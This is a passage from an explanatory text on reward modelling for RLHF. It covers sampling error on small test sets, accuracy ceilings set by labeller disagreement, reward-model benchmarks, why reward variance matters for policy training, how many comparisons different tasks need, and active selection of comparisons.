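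### What fifty comparisons can show

A held-out set is a sample, so its accuracy comes with an error. For accuracy *p* on *n* independent comparisons, the approximate 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A measured accuracy of 70% has a 95% margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points if the test uses 5,000 comparisons, and about 13 points if it uses 50. So a small-data model that scores 70% on 50 comparisons could have a true accuracy anywhere from 57% to 83%. The kidney-allocation models were tested on roughly a hundred held-out answers per person. For one participant, the learned rules predicted 78% of the choices correctly and the linear model predicted 76%, a difference of about two answers.

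To tell which of two models is better, it helps to test them on the same comparisons and look only at those where they disagree. Suppose one gets 38 of 50 right and the other 35, and they disagree on nine, which split six to three. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about half the time. Even with large benchmarks, it is hard to tell the top models apart when their scores are close. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) could not separate its model from GPT-4o on 4,711 pairs, and calculated that it would need 13 times as many.

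Someone with only 50 comparisons can't spare many for testing. Holding out ten leaves an interval of about ±28 points. *Cross-validation* uses the data more fully:

1. Divide the 50 comparisons into five groups of ten.
2. Fit the model on four groups and test it on the fifth.
3. Repeat until each group has served as the test, then pool the 50 results.

The pooled accuracy has an error of roughly ±13 percentage points. It is usually slightly too low, because each model trained on only 40 comparisons and the final one will use all 50. It becomes too high if the developer also uses it to choose the prior or the features. Among twenty settings that are all truly 70% accurate, the best would score about 82% by luck if their errors were independent. The developer can avoid this by making those choices with a second round of cross-validation inside each training set.

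Measuring calibration requires still more data. With 50 predictions in five bins of ten, even a perfectly calibrated model will typically show a calibration error of about 10 percentage points. Log loss is more practical for a small dataset because it doesn't require bins.

### The ceiling that inconsistent labels set

No model can reach 100% accuracy if people would answer the same question differently. Ziegler and colleagues asked contractors to pick the best of four texts and sent 5% of the questions to five people each. On sentiment and on summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, where chance would give 25%. They agreed with the contractors 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. Some disagreement is unavoidable, since all four texts came from one policy and were often about equally good. But the contractors agreed with the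 researchers less than the researchers did with each other, so a model that predicted the contractors' choices perfectly would still have missed part of what the researchers wanted.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues report that labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. We can turn this into a ceiling on accuracy by assuming that one answer in each pair is really better and that every labeller picks it with the same probability *q*, independently of the others. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

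$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.73 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \frac{1+\sqrt{2(0.73)-1}}{2} \approx 0.84$$

A labeller's recorded choice matches the better answer 84% of the time, so a predictor that always names the better answer would score 84% on such data. A reward model with 75% accuracy is therefore only 9 percentage points below the limit.

The calculation fails if some pairs are harder than others. Suppose everyone agrees on 46% of the pairs and tosses a coin on the rest. Labellers still agree 73% of the time (46% plus half of 54%), but the best possible accuracy is now also 73%. If judgements are independent but difficulty varies, the best possible accuracy lies between 73% and the 84% calculated for equally hard pairs. Real disagreement seems to be uneven. In MultiPref, a dataset with several judgements of each pair, Wang, He and colleagues found that people took opposite sides on overall quality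 in 46% of examples, while their judgements of harmlessness were fully consistent in 87%.

Labellers' errors may not be independent. If they all prefer the longer answer, they agree more often and the calculated ceiling on a model's accuracy rises, but it is then a ceiling on predicting their choices, including the bad ones. If two labellers disagree because they have consistently different tastes, a model that is given each labeller's identity can exceed the calculated ceiling.

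For one person, the ceiling can be estimated by repeating questions. Someone who gives the same answer both times to 16 of 20 repeated questions has an estimated ceiling of 89%. This estimate is rough, because the 95% interval for the repeat rate runs from 58% to 92%, which puts the ceiling between about 70% and 96%. People may also remember their first answer, so the repeats should come some time later. In cross-validation, both copies of a question belong in the same group.

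Collecting several judgements on each test pair can also raise the highest score a model can reach. If each judgement is right 84% of the time, a majority of three independent ones is right 93% of the time. A few test pairs with three judgements each may therefore reveal more about a good model than the same number of judgements on separate pairs.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Public benchmarks mostly avoid this ceiling by using questions with known right answers. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the main Skywork-Reward-V2 model now scores 97.6% on the original RewardBench, which leaves little room to tell good models apart. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts. About 70% of these are real, previously unpublished requests to chatbots, so reward models are unlikely to have trained on them. Outside the "ties" domain, each prompt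 has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the model has to give the right one the highest score, so guessing earns 25%.

| Domain | Prompts | How the test separates right from wrong | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agree on whether an answer is accurate | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checks a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 |
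| Maths | 183 | Majority vote, then a check by hand | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Written criteria, then a check by hand | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | The wrong answers respond to a slightly altered prompt | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Every correct answer should beat every wrong one | 81.2 |

The ties domain has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model loses marks if its scores differ more among the correct answers than between correct and wrong ones, because a policy trained on such scores might learn to output only "red".

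The Skywork model led in June 2025 with an average of 84.1. A year later, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reported in *Skill-RM* that the language model Qwen3.5-27B scored 81.1 when they simply asked it to judge, and 85.0 when it followed a written evaluation procedure and could consult criteria or run code. With extra evidence for each example, such as a reference answer, the second setup reached 86.0. The average weights all six domains equally, so the small ones add a lot of noise. Sampling error alone is about ±2 points on the Skywork average, so the top two are close to level. The Stanford AIMS Lab's database, *Reward Modeling*, lists the benchmark as not yet saturated.

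A developer who needs a model for one kind of task learns little from its overall rank, because an average can hide large differences between tasks. The method in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) scored 81.9 on precise instructions, against 64.1 for Skywork, but 72.4 on safety, against Skywork's 96.7. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues measured how well models rank answers by whether they follow instructions, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation to the correct one. Skywork scored 0.13 and their own system scored 0.52.

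Another benchmark, RM-Bench, tests whether a model puts content above style. According to *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), its pairs combine small deliberate errors with changes of style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that an older Skywork model with 27 billion weights got 89% of the easy pairs right but 42% of the hard ones, below the 50% expected from guessing. The main V2 model gets 86.5% of the hard pairs right.

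Newer benchmarks tend to be specialised. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (November 2026) tests whether reward models can put several long research reports in exactly the right order, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests them on the preferences of individual users.

### Why an accurate model can teach slowly

Malik and colleagues also checked whether their benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven standard tests. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. They then used 17 reward models to train a policy with reinforcement learning, and the benchmark scores predicted the results much less well. Models that scored anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest scorers hardly improved the policy, because they came from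 a different base model than the policy or had trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a leading reward model rather than use the model itself. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among the top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after RLHF.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) partly explain this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the distances between them. The further an answer's score is above the policy's average, the more training raises that answer's probability. If all the answers the policy tends to write get nearly the same score, none is far above average and the policy barely changes.

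Suppose a policy writes three answers equally often, and their true values are 0, 0.5 and 1. One reward model scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, which is the correct order. Another scores them 0.5, 0 and 1, which puts one of the three pairs in the wrong order. In the simplest version of the learning rule, the true quality of the policy's answers at first rises 25 times as fast with the second model as with the first.

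Razin and colleagues measure this spread by the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over answers that the policy itself writes. Their first theorem says that the time needed to raise the average reward by any fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\left(\text{average reward variance}\right)^{-1/3}$$

so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the learned one. A second theorem says that for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model that teaches arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one that teaches fast. The inaccurate model works by giving one good answer a far higher score than everything else. This theorem assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, and both assume exact gradients, which real training only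 estimates.

Multiplying all the scores by a large number may not help when the variance is low, because noise can then dominate the estimated gradient, and multiplying amplifies the noise too. In preliminary experiments, rescaling didn't change the pattern. The reward models in the main experiments already shared a common scale, so a model with low variance was one that scored the policy's answers within a small part of its range.

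Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion weights, treating a large reward model as the true reward. Five learned reward models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy's own answers. A sixth ranked answers exactly as the true reward did, but its scores were closer together. It was 100% accurate, with a variance of 0.11, yet the policy improved much more slowly with it than with learned models that were only 59 to 66% accurate on the policy's own answers and had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training with a learned model even worked better than training with the true reward.

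| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the gain in true reward after one pass |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on answers from other models | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

These correlations come from at most seven reward functions, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so the negative signs don't mean that accuracy is harmful. Accuracy matters more with longer training. The gains from the learned models levelled off sooner and could reverse, an effect called overoptimisation. The last row suggests that a reward model needs both properties, and developers can measure both only on answers from the policy they intend to train.

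None of this affects a model that only ranks a fixed list, because only the order of the scores matters and no policy learns from the gaps between them. The same is true of choosing the best of several finished answers, where Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. This fits the strong correlation Malik and colleagues found when choosing the best of 16 answers.

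For a fixed list, the choice of test pairs matters more. If a funder will support 100 of 1,000 grant applications, about 82% of random pairs fall on the same side of the cutoff, and their order doesn't affect who gets funded. Comparing applications just above the cutoff with those just below it is a harder test and closer to the decision the funder has to make.

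## How many comparisons are needed?

A model may need from about fifty to several million comparisons, depending mostly on how much it has to learn from them. Fifty can be enough if someone has already chosen a handful of features and the model only has to learn their weights. Without such features, the number rises quickly, as researchers found when they first trained deep networks on people's choices.

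### Hundreds of comparisons for a simulated robot

Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on eight tasks, such as running, swimming and balancing a pole. A contractor watched two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one in which better things happened. Meanwhile, the policy kept training against the current reward model, which was continually updated with the contractor's latest answers.

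With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained directly on the true reward. The researchers also replaced the person with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. On most tasks, a human comparison was 50 to 100 percent as useful as one from the program. People did better than the program at teaching a four-legged robot to walk, apparently because their instructions told them to prefer clips in which it stood upright. The results with people are less certain than those with the program because each result with people comes from a single training run.

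Atari games took more comparisons, partly because the reward model had to learn from pixels. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the policies learned a lot in most of the seven games and matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning in some. In Q\*bert, the policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, and the policy did better than one trained on the game's own score.

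The method also worked where no score existed. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright each time from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. A comparison typically took three to five seconds, and each experiment with contractors needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

Christiano and colleagues used about a hundred times as many comparisons as Riad Akrour's group had a few years earlier. Akrour's group had hand-coded features and much simpler tasks, so there was less to learn from the comparisons. Their comparisons were also of whole runs, while Christiano and colleagues used short clips, which are much quicker to judge. The hundredfold increase in comparisons therefore took less than ten times as much human time. The reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips but less per frame, so two projects with the same number of comparisons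 may have needed very different amounts of work.

The reward model for the robots was a small network, but it still had more than 4,000 weights to fit with 700 comparisons. Along with the 10% allowance for random answers, two precautions kept it from memorising them. The researchers trained an *ensemble* of three networks on different random samples of the comparisons and averaged their scores. They also penalised large weights, adjusting the penalty to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

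"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested which parts of its method mattered by removing them one at a time, with a program making the comparisons instead of people. Collecting all the comparisons at the start worked badly. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played very long rallies. The robots also learned much less from the same number of comparisons when single frames replaced clips. Asking about the pairs on which the three networks disagreed most was less clearly useful, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

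### Five thousand choices for style, sixty thousand for summaries

Ziegler and colleagues started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights, which had already learned a lot about language. In the style tasks, the model wrote four continuations of a passage from a book, and labellers picked the happiest or the most vividly descriptive one. A choice among four carries up to two bits of information, twice as much as a choice between two.

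When a model was trained on 5,000 such choices, labellers preferred its continuations over the original model's in 88% of cases for happiness and 86% for description. Models trained on 20,000 choices were barely better, winning 52% and 53% of direct comparisons with those trained on 5,000. Results got worse only with fewer than 5,000 choices.

Summarising was harder, and more data did not consistently help. For Reddit posts, the model trained on 60,000 choices beat the one trained on 15,000 in 79% of contests but lost to the one trained on 30,000 in 60%. For news articles, the 60,000-choice model beat the 30,000-choice one and narrowly lost to the 15,000-choice one. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the results were noisy, since training runs vary and repeating them with people is expensive.

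The models trained on 60,000 comparisons mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labellers preferred the models' summaries to ones written by people in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively, but they liked summaries from a program that copied the first three sentences even more. If labellers reward copying, more comparisons from them will teach the model to copy more reliably.

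The contrast with style suggests that the number of comparisons needed depends on what the pretrained model already represents. Earlier research had shown that a language model can learn to recognise positive text from very few labelled examples, so the reward model only had to learn from the 5,000 choices that people wanted this quality. A good summary also has to be true to its source, and before training, only 6 of 30 GPT-2 summaries were accurate on each dataset. The tasks differed in other ways, including text length, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

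### What each doubling adds

Beyond tens of thousands of comparisons, improving a reward model noticeably usually takes several times as much data. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* cites an estimate by Stiennon and colleagues that each doubling of their comparisons of summaries, up to about 65,000, added 1.1 percentage points to the reward model's accuracy. If that rate continued, ten times as much data would add under 4 points. However, Meta's reward models for Llama 2 were still improving at 2.9 million comparisons.

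*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* also measured the effect of doubling the number of comparisons on four public datasets, which had between 30,000 and 200,000 comparisons each. The gain was largest for SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, averaging between 2.4% and 4.7% depending on the reward model. On all four datasets, the larger reward models gained less from each doubling, as one would expect if they already represented more of the information in the comparisons.

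Those figures come from held-out comparisons in the same dataset. On RewardBench, which covers a wider range of tasks, adding data from the same source often didn't help and sometimes made the model worse. A model trained on 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF did better than one trained on 140,000 from Bai and colleagues' dataset. A developer whose reward model has stopped improving may gain more from a different source than from another 100,000 comparisons of the same kind.

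### Learning from forum votes first

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* adds an extra training stage on public data. If the number of comparisons needed depends on what the network already represents, this stage should help most when human comparisons are scarce. The researchers tested this with models of up to 52 billion weights, training them first on millions of public pairs and then on small datasets covering summaries, common sense and ethics.

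With 500 fine-tuning pairs, the extra stage clearly helped models with more than about a billion weights, but not smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped the large models, but by less. Most of the test questions had a definite right answer, so these results are more about how well a network learns distinctions in general than about how well it learns people's tastes.

The form of the forum data also mattered. From each pair of posts, a better post A and a worse post B, the researchers made two new pairs by adding labels. They trained the model to score "good: A" above "bad: A", and "bad: B" above "good: B". Compared with training it to score A above B, this raised accuracy after fine-tuning by about 5% with 500 pairs and 2% with 5,000. They argue that a model trained on the original pairs learns a detailed ranking of forum posts and then has to unlearn parts of it.

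Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, took the idea further by training models of 1.5 to 72 billion weights, from Alibaba's Qwen family, on 15 million pairs. Each pair was two replies to the same question on Stack Exchange, and the reply with more net votes counted as preferred. They chose Stack Exchange after it gave much better results than Reddit or Quora in a trial with 800,000 pairs from each site. Pairs from its mathematics board alone did about as well as pairs from the whole site, even on tests of general conversation.

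What the additional pairs taught depended on the test:

- On tests with deliberately flawed answers, such as ones that were well written but off the topic, the loss fell steadily for models of every size.
- On tests with a correct answer, including mathematics and programming, the 72-billion-weight model improved throughout. The smallest model improved on none of them.
- On tests of people's or GPT-4's subjective preferences, more pairs brought no steady improvement at any size.

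Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect that style explains part of the last result. As training went on, their models relied less on length and formatting, while many of the judges behind the tests still favoured long answers. But style can't be the whole explanation, because correcting for it hardly changed the results on a set of carefully checked expert judgements, and performance there didn't improve with more data either. The researchers leave the question open.

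A reward model can learn a shortcut, such as favoring longer replies, from relatively few comparisons and then need millions to learn the exceptions. The 72-billion-weight model needed much of its data to learn to ignore length. Early in training, it was right on 82% of the pairs in which people preferred the longer reply, but on only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. Its accuracy on the first group then stayed roughly level, while its accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the number of training pairs.

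The researchers then fine-tuned their models on three ordinary preference datasets of very different sizes. The table shows the accuracy of the 72-billion-weight model with and without the forum stage. The middle column averages eight tests whose questions have correct answers, and the last column covers real users' choices on Chatbot Arena.

| Fine-tuning data | Correct answers, without → with forum stage | Users' choices, without → with forum stage |
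|---|---|---|
| 7,000 comparisons (HelpSteer2) | 69.7% → 74.9% | 64.8% → 66.7% |
| 100,000 comparisons (UltraFeedback) | 72.2% → 75.5% | 65.1% → 66.9% |
| 800,000 comparisons (RLHFlow) | 78.1% → 79.0% | 68.1% → 68.9% |

The forum stage helped most with the least data. On tests with correct answers, the gain was 5.2 percentage points with 7,000 comparisons and 0.8 with 800,000. After the forum stage, 7,000 comparisons gave better results than 100,000 did without it. The two figures within each cell show the effect of the forum stage, but differences between rows may not come from quantity alone, because trained people judged HelpSteer2 while a language model judged UltraFeedback. For a model with 7 billion weights, the gain with 7,000 comparisons was half as large, at 2.6 points.

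The forum stage also improved accuracy on users' choices after fine-tuning, even though adding forum pairs without fine-tuning had not steadily improved it. The network apparently learned useful distinctions from forum votes, then learned which of them people cared about from a small number of direct comparisons.

### More comparisons or more practice

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, concluded that RLHF benefits much less from extra data and computation than pretraining does. The weak returns came mainly from training the policy. They trained it on more than 200,000 prompts, and its reward rose throughout, but its results on mathematics and programming tests soon levelled off. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), performance even fell as the share of newly collected training data rose from 10% to 20% and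 50%.

More data for the reward model did help. Hou and colleagues trained reward models on solutions to as many as 11,000 mathematics questions and used them to pick the best of several new solutions. A set of 55,000 training examples could come from all 11,000 questions with 5 solutions each, or from an eighth of the questions with 40 solutions each. For a given number of examples, more questions always worked better than more solutions per question. The labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so the result may not fully apply to matters of taste. It still suggests that a developer with a fixed budget should spread comparisons over many prompts.

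Recent work suggests that additional comparisons bring diminishing returns rather than reaching a fixed limit. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the improvement a policy can achieve grows extremely slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Better data can improve predictions of subjective preferences, even though more forum votes alone did not. The main Skywork model, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained on filtered pairs, predicted 77% of users' choices on the Chatbot Arena test, compared with 64% for the best earlier open model. The Skywork score may be somewhat inflated if any of the model's 40-odd public data sources contain similar judgements.

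Many projects use far fewer comparisons. *RightDiff* (2026) describes a reward model that writes an assessment before judging. The researchers took 50,000 comparisons for fine-tuning and another 5,000 for reinforcement learning from a public pool of about 109,000. For reinforcement learning, they chose pairs that the fine-tuned model judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts.

### Estimating the number for a new project

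For a model that weighs a short list of features, a rough calculation gives the number. Suppose there are *d* independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and *n* comparisons between randomly chosen options. If *q* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the comparisons, where *p* is the probability of the choice, the fitted gap between two typical options has an error of about

$$\text{standard error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{nq}}$$

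When the likelier option wins about 72% of the time, *q* is 0.2, and twenty comparisons per feature give an error of 0.5. If the true gap is 1, so that A beats B 73% of the time, the model will typically predict between 62% and 82%. That is accurate enough for many purposes, and a model with five to ten features would need 100 to 200 comparisons to achieve it. Halving the error takes four times as much data.

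The food-rescue participants answered only five or six questions per factor, which would give an error of about 0.9. With so few answers, a good prior matters a lot. The kidney-allocation models had more than 60 training comparisons per feature in the first study, so their errors should have been below 0.3.

With good features, the same rule requires far fewer comparisons. Fitting a separate weight to each of the 4,096 numbers in an embedding would take about 80,000 comparisons, while fitting ten well-chosen directions would take 200. The rule doesn't predict how many comparisons a whole network needs. At twenty per weight, a network with 72 billion weights would need more than a trillion, yet 7,000 were enough to produce a useful reward model, because pretraining had already determined most of what those weights represent.

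Noise raises the number. If a share ε of the labels is reversed at random, each comparison carries less information, and reaching the same precision on close choices takes more of them by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

| Labels reversed | Comparisons needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |

Large datasets can make up for some wrong labels. When *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* reversed 30% of the labels in its four datasets, most reward models kept more than 90% of their best accuracy. But the worst kept only 79%, which would turn an accuracy of 70% into 55%, barely better than guessing. The models' predicted probabilities also moved closer to 50%.

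Richer labels can reduce the number of comparisons needed. *ResponseRank* (2025) used agreement between labellers as a sign of how strong each preference was, and matched ordinary training's score on RewardBench 2 with about 30% fewer pairs.

Putting the experiments and the calculation together gives these orders of magnitude for reasonably careful labels:

| What the comparisons have to teach | Starting point | Rough number |
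|---|---|---|
| One person's weights for 5 to 10 features | A short list of features and a weak prior | 100 to 200 |
| The same weights | A prior fitted to similar people | A few dozen |
| What counts as success in one simulated task | An untrained network | 700 to 5,000 |
| One quality of text, such as cheerfulness | A pretrained language model | About 5,000 |
| General helpfulness on many kinds of prompt | A language model already trained on forum votes | 5,000 to 10,000 |
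| General helpfulness on many kinds of prompt | A pretrained language model | 50,000 to 1 million |

The ranges are wide because these projects differed in their tasks, their labellers and how good a result they needed. A developer who has collected some comparisons can get a better estimate by fitting the model to a quarter of them, then half, then all, and measuring each version on the same held-out set. If the last doubling added 3 points, the next will probably add a little less. If it added nothing, the developer should first check whether the model has reached the limit set by inconsistent labels. The held-out set should resemble the prompts and answers the model will later score, because more comparisons may still improve the model on one kind of prompt after they have stopped helping on another.

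## Can choosing the comparisons well replace having many?

A model can often already predict most of what a randomly chosen comparison would show. In *active selection*, a program or developer asks for the comparisons whose answers are expected to improve the model most. Researchers first developed the idea for small-data preference models, because one person will answer only a limited number of questions. RLHF developers have since adopted it to reduce labelling.

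Suppose a car buyer would pay somewhere between $0 and $8,000 extra for a hybrid engine, and a program has to find the amount. It offers a choice between an ordinary car and a hybrid that costs $4,000 more. If the buyer takes the hybrid, the next hybrid offered costs $6,000 more than the ordinary car, and if not, $2,000 more. Each answer halves the range, so ten answers narrow it to about $8. If the program picked the price differences at random, ten answers would typically leave a range of about $1,450, and narrowing it to $8 would take about 2,000 answers.

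This large reduction in comparisons works only if the buyer never makes a mistake. As the price nears the buyer's limit, buying and not buying become almost equally attractive, so mistakes become more likely. A single wrong answer confines the rest of the search to the wrong half of the remaining prices.

### Uncertainty that an answer can reduce

One simple rule is to ask about the pair for which the model's prediction is closest to 50%. But a prediction of 50% can arise in two ways. Suppose two fitted models explain a person's past choices equally well. For one pair of options, one model predicts a 10% chance that the person picks A, and the other predicts 90%. For another pair, both predict 50%. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs.

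Asking about the pair on which the models disagree would nearly settle which model is right. If the person picks A, the probability that the model that gave A a 90% chance is right rises from one half to 90%, by Bayes' rule. The answer for the other pair would not change these probabilities, because both models gave each option a 50% chance. Statisticians call disagreement between plausible models *epistemic* uncertainty, and more data can remove it. Randomness in the choice itself is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which remains however much data one collects.

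The *expected information gain* of a question separates the two. If *p* is the probability that one plausible model gives to A, the gain is

$$H(\text{average of } p) - \text{average of } H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where *H* measures in bits how unpredictable a choice is. The formula takes the total uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the part that would remain if one knew which model was right.

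| Predictions of the two models | Average | Variance | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 90% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |
| 70% and 90% | 80% | 0.01 | 0.05 bits |
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 bits |

Choosing by the average alone would rank a pair that can't teach the models anything above one that can teach them a little.

### Rules for choosing

In a linear utility model, an error-free answer rules out every set of weights that implies the opposite choice. A program can therefore pick the question that splits the remaining sets most evenly, as in the hybrid example. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) works out how much this helps compared with *passive* learning, where the pairs come from a source the learner doesn't control.

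In the worst case, the number of comparisons that passive learning needs to predict new choices under Bradley–Terry noise grows exponentially with the accuracy required. The proof uses a source that supplies only near ties, so each answer is close to a coin toss. If the pairs are reasonably well spread out, the number grows much more slowly. Recovering the weights can be impossible even without noise. If one grant application in every pair is better on all features, it always wins, and the answers give no information about how the person trades one feature against another.

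A learner that constructs its own pairs avoids both problems. Without noise, Ge and colleagues show that it needs a number of questions proportional to

$$m \log\frac{\sqrt{m}}{\varepsilon}$$

where *m* is the number of features and ε is the acceptable error in the weights. With ten features and an error of 0.01, that is roughly 70 questions, and halving the error adds only about one per feature. With noise, the learner repeats each question and accepts the majority answer. If a person favours one option 75% of the time, nine repeats give the right majority 95% of the time. At 60%, it takes about 65. Questions that split the remaining weights evenly tend to be close calls, so repeats can use up most of the budget, and people may remember their earlier answers. The learner must also be able to create options with whatever features it chooses. That is easy for hypothetical grant applications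 but hard for text, where it would mean writing an answer to match a prescribed embedding.

Choosing comparisons by expected information gain tolerates unexpected answers better, because they make some weights less probable without ruling them out. It also avoids a flaw in some earlier robotics methods, which maximised the volume of weights that an answer was expected to remove. Those methods could ask someone to compare an option with itself. Every set of weights gives each answer to that question a 50% chance, so they counted half the volume as removed. The expected information gain is zero, because the answer doesn't change how plausible any set is.

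For neural networks, developers often use an ensemble in place of the full distribution of plausible models, and ask about the pair on which its members' predictions vary most. Christiano and colleagues got mixed results with this rule.

*Optimal design* chooses the whole set of comparisons before anyone answers, which suits a company that sends thousands of pairs to labellers at once. Suppose an error in one weight does nine times as much harm as an equally uncertain estimate of another. If a share *s* of the comparisons tests the important weight and the rest test the other, the expected harm is proportional to

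$$\frac{9}{s} + \frac{1}{1-s}$$

An even split gives 20. The minimum is 16, with three quarters of the comparisons on the important weight.

### Fifteen questions about mini-golf

In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) tested choosing comparisons by information gain with people teaching a robot arm a version of mini-golf. Each of ten participants gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot was not given the scores or the targets' locations. It could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, and it learned from comparisons in which a participant watched two shots and chose the better one.

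Every participant answered 15 questions for each of three methods, in shuffled order, plus five random questions for testing. After training, the robot played the best shot according to each method, and the participant rated each shot from 1 to 9.

| Model and choice of questions | Accuracy on test questions | Rating of the best shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen by information gain | 74% | 6.9 |
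| Gaussian process, random | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear, chosen by information gain | 62% | 3.4 |

With the same kind of model, choosing the questions well raised accuracy by 12 percentage points. The test had only 50 answers in all, but the differences from the other two methods were statistically significant. The linear model did badly even with well-chosen questions, because it could learn that faster or further left was better, but not that a moderate speed was best. The shot it rated highest was therefore always near the edge of the robot's range.

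How much selecting questions seems to help also depends on the test. In simulations, Bıyık and colleagues found that random questions could look as good as selected ones if the test consisted mostly of dull behaviour, such as a car creeping back and forth, because random training questions contain plenty of it too. They therefore chose test behaviours that differed clearly from one another.

### Twenty thousand labels instead of two hundred thousand

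The largest reported saving for language models comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma model with nine billion weights on up to 200,000 prompts about writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. They compared four ways of running RLHF:

1. In *offline* RLHF, all the comparisons are between answers from the starting policy. The researchers fit a reward model to them and then train the policy.
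2. In *periodic* RLHF, they switch to answers from the improved policy after every 25,600 comparisons, and each time retrain both models from their starting points.
3. In *online* RLHF, they update both models after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, the current policy writes 16 answers and the program picks two at random to compare.
4. *Information-directed exploration* is online RLHF with a better choice of pair.

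To make that choice, the researchers attached an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model. The networks share the main model's embedding, so together they add less than 5% to its size. Each also includes a fixed network with random weights, which helps make their predictions differ where there is little data. The 16 answers form 120 possible pairs, and the program selects the pair for which the predicted probability that one answer beats the other varies most across the ensemble.

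One prompt asked whether a remark about getting water from food was positive or negative. The ensemble varied least on the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. It varied most on "positive" and "Neutral.", where a labeller's choice would show which answer was right.

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. Several causes of this tenfold saving don't involve choosing which pair to label. Unlike offline RLHF, the online method collects comparisons of new answers from the current policy. It also trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 answers, and Asghari and colleagues add a small positive constant to every training signal because the policy otherwise collapsed after a while.

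Information-directed exploration improves further on online RLHF. The two differ mainly in how they choose the pair to compare, though information-directed exploration also uses a reward model with larger last layers. Larger layers alone didn't help the other methods, so the improvement probably comes from the selection. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and selection each bring large gains, but the tenfold figure is for both together. They say earlier work on active selection for language models reduced the data needed by a factor of two to five.

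A simulator labelled the comparisons instead of people. It was a reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It converted its scores into probabilities with the Bradley–Terry formula and drew each choice at random from them. It also judged the final policies. Its choices were noisy, but they always followed one fixed set of scores and exactly the formula used to train the new reward model. Human labellers do neither, so the reduction in comparisons needed could be smaller with people.

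The paper also gives a 1,000-fold reduction in the number of comparisons needed, which is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's win rates and extended both. The extended curves imply that a million selected comparisons would do as well as a billion in offline RLHF. A billion is 5,000 times as many as the offline method had in the experiment, and a small error in the shape of either curve would greatly change the estimated reduction.

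### Uncertain pairs or unequal pairs

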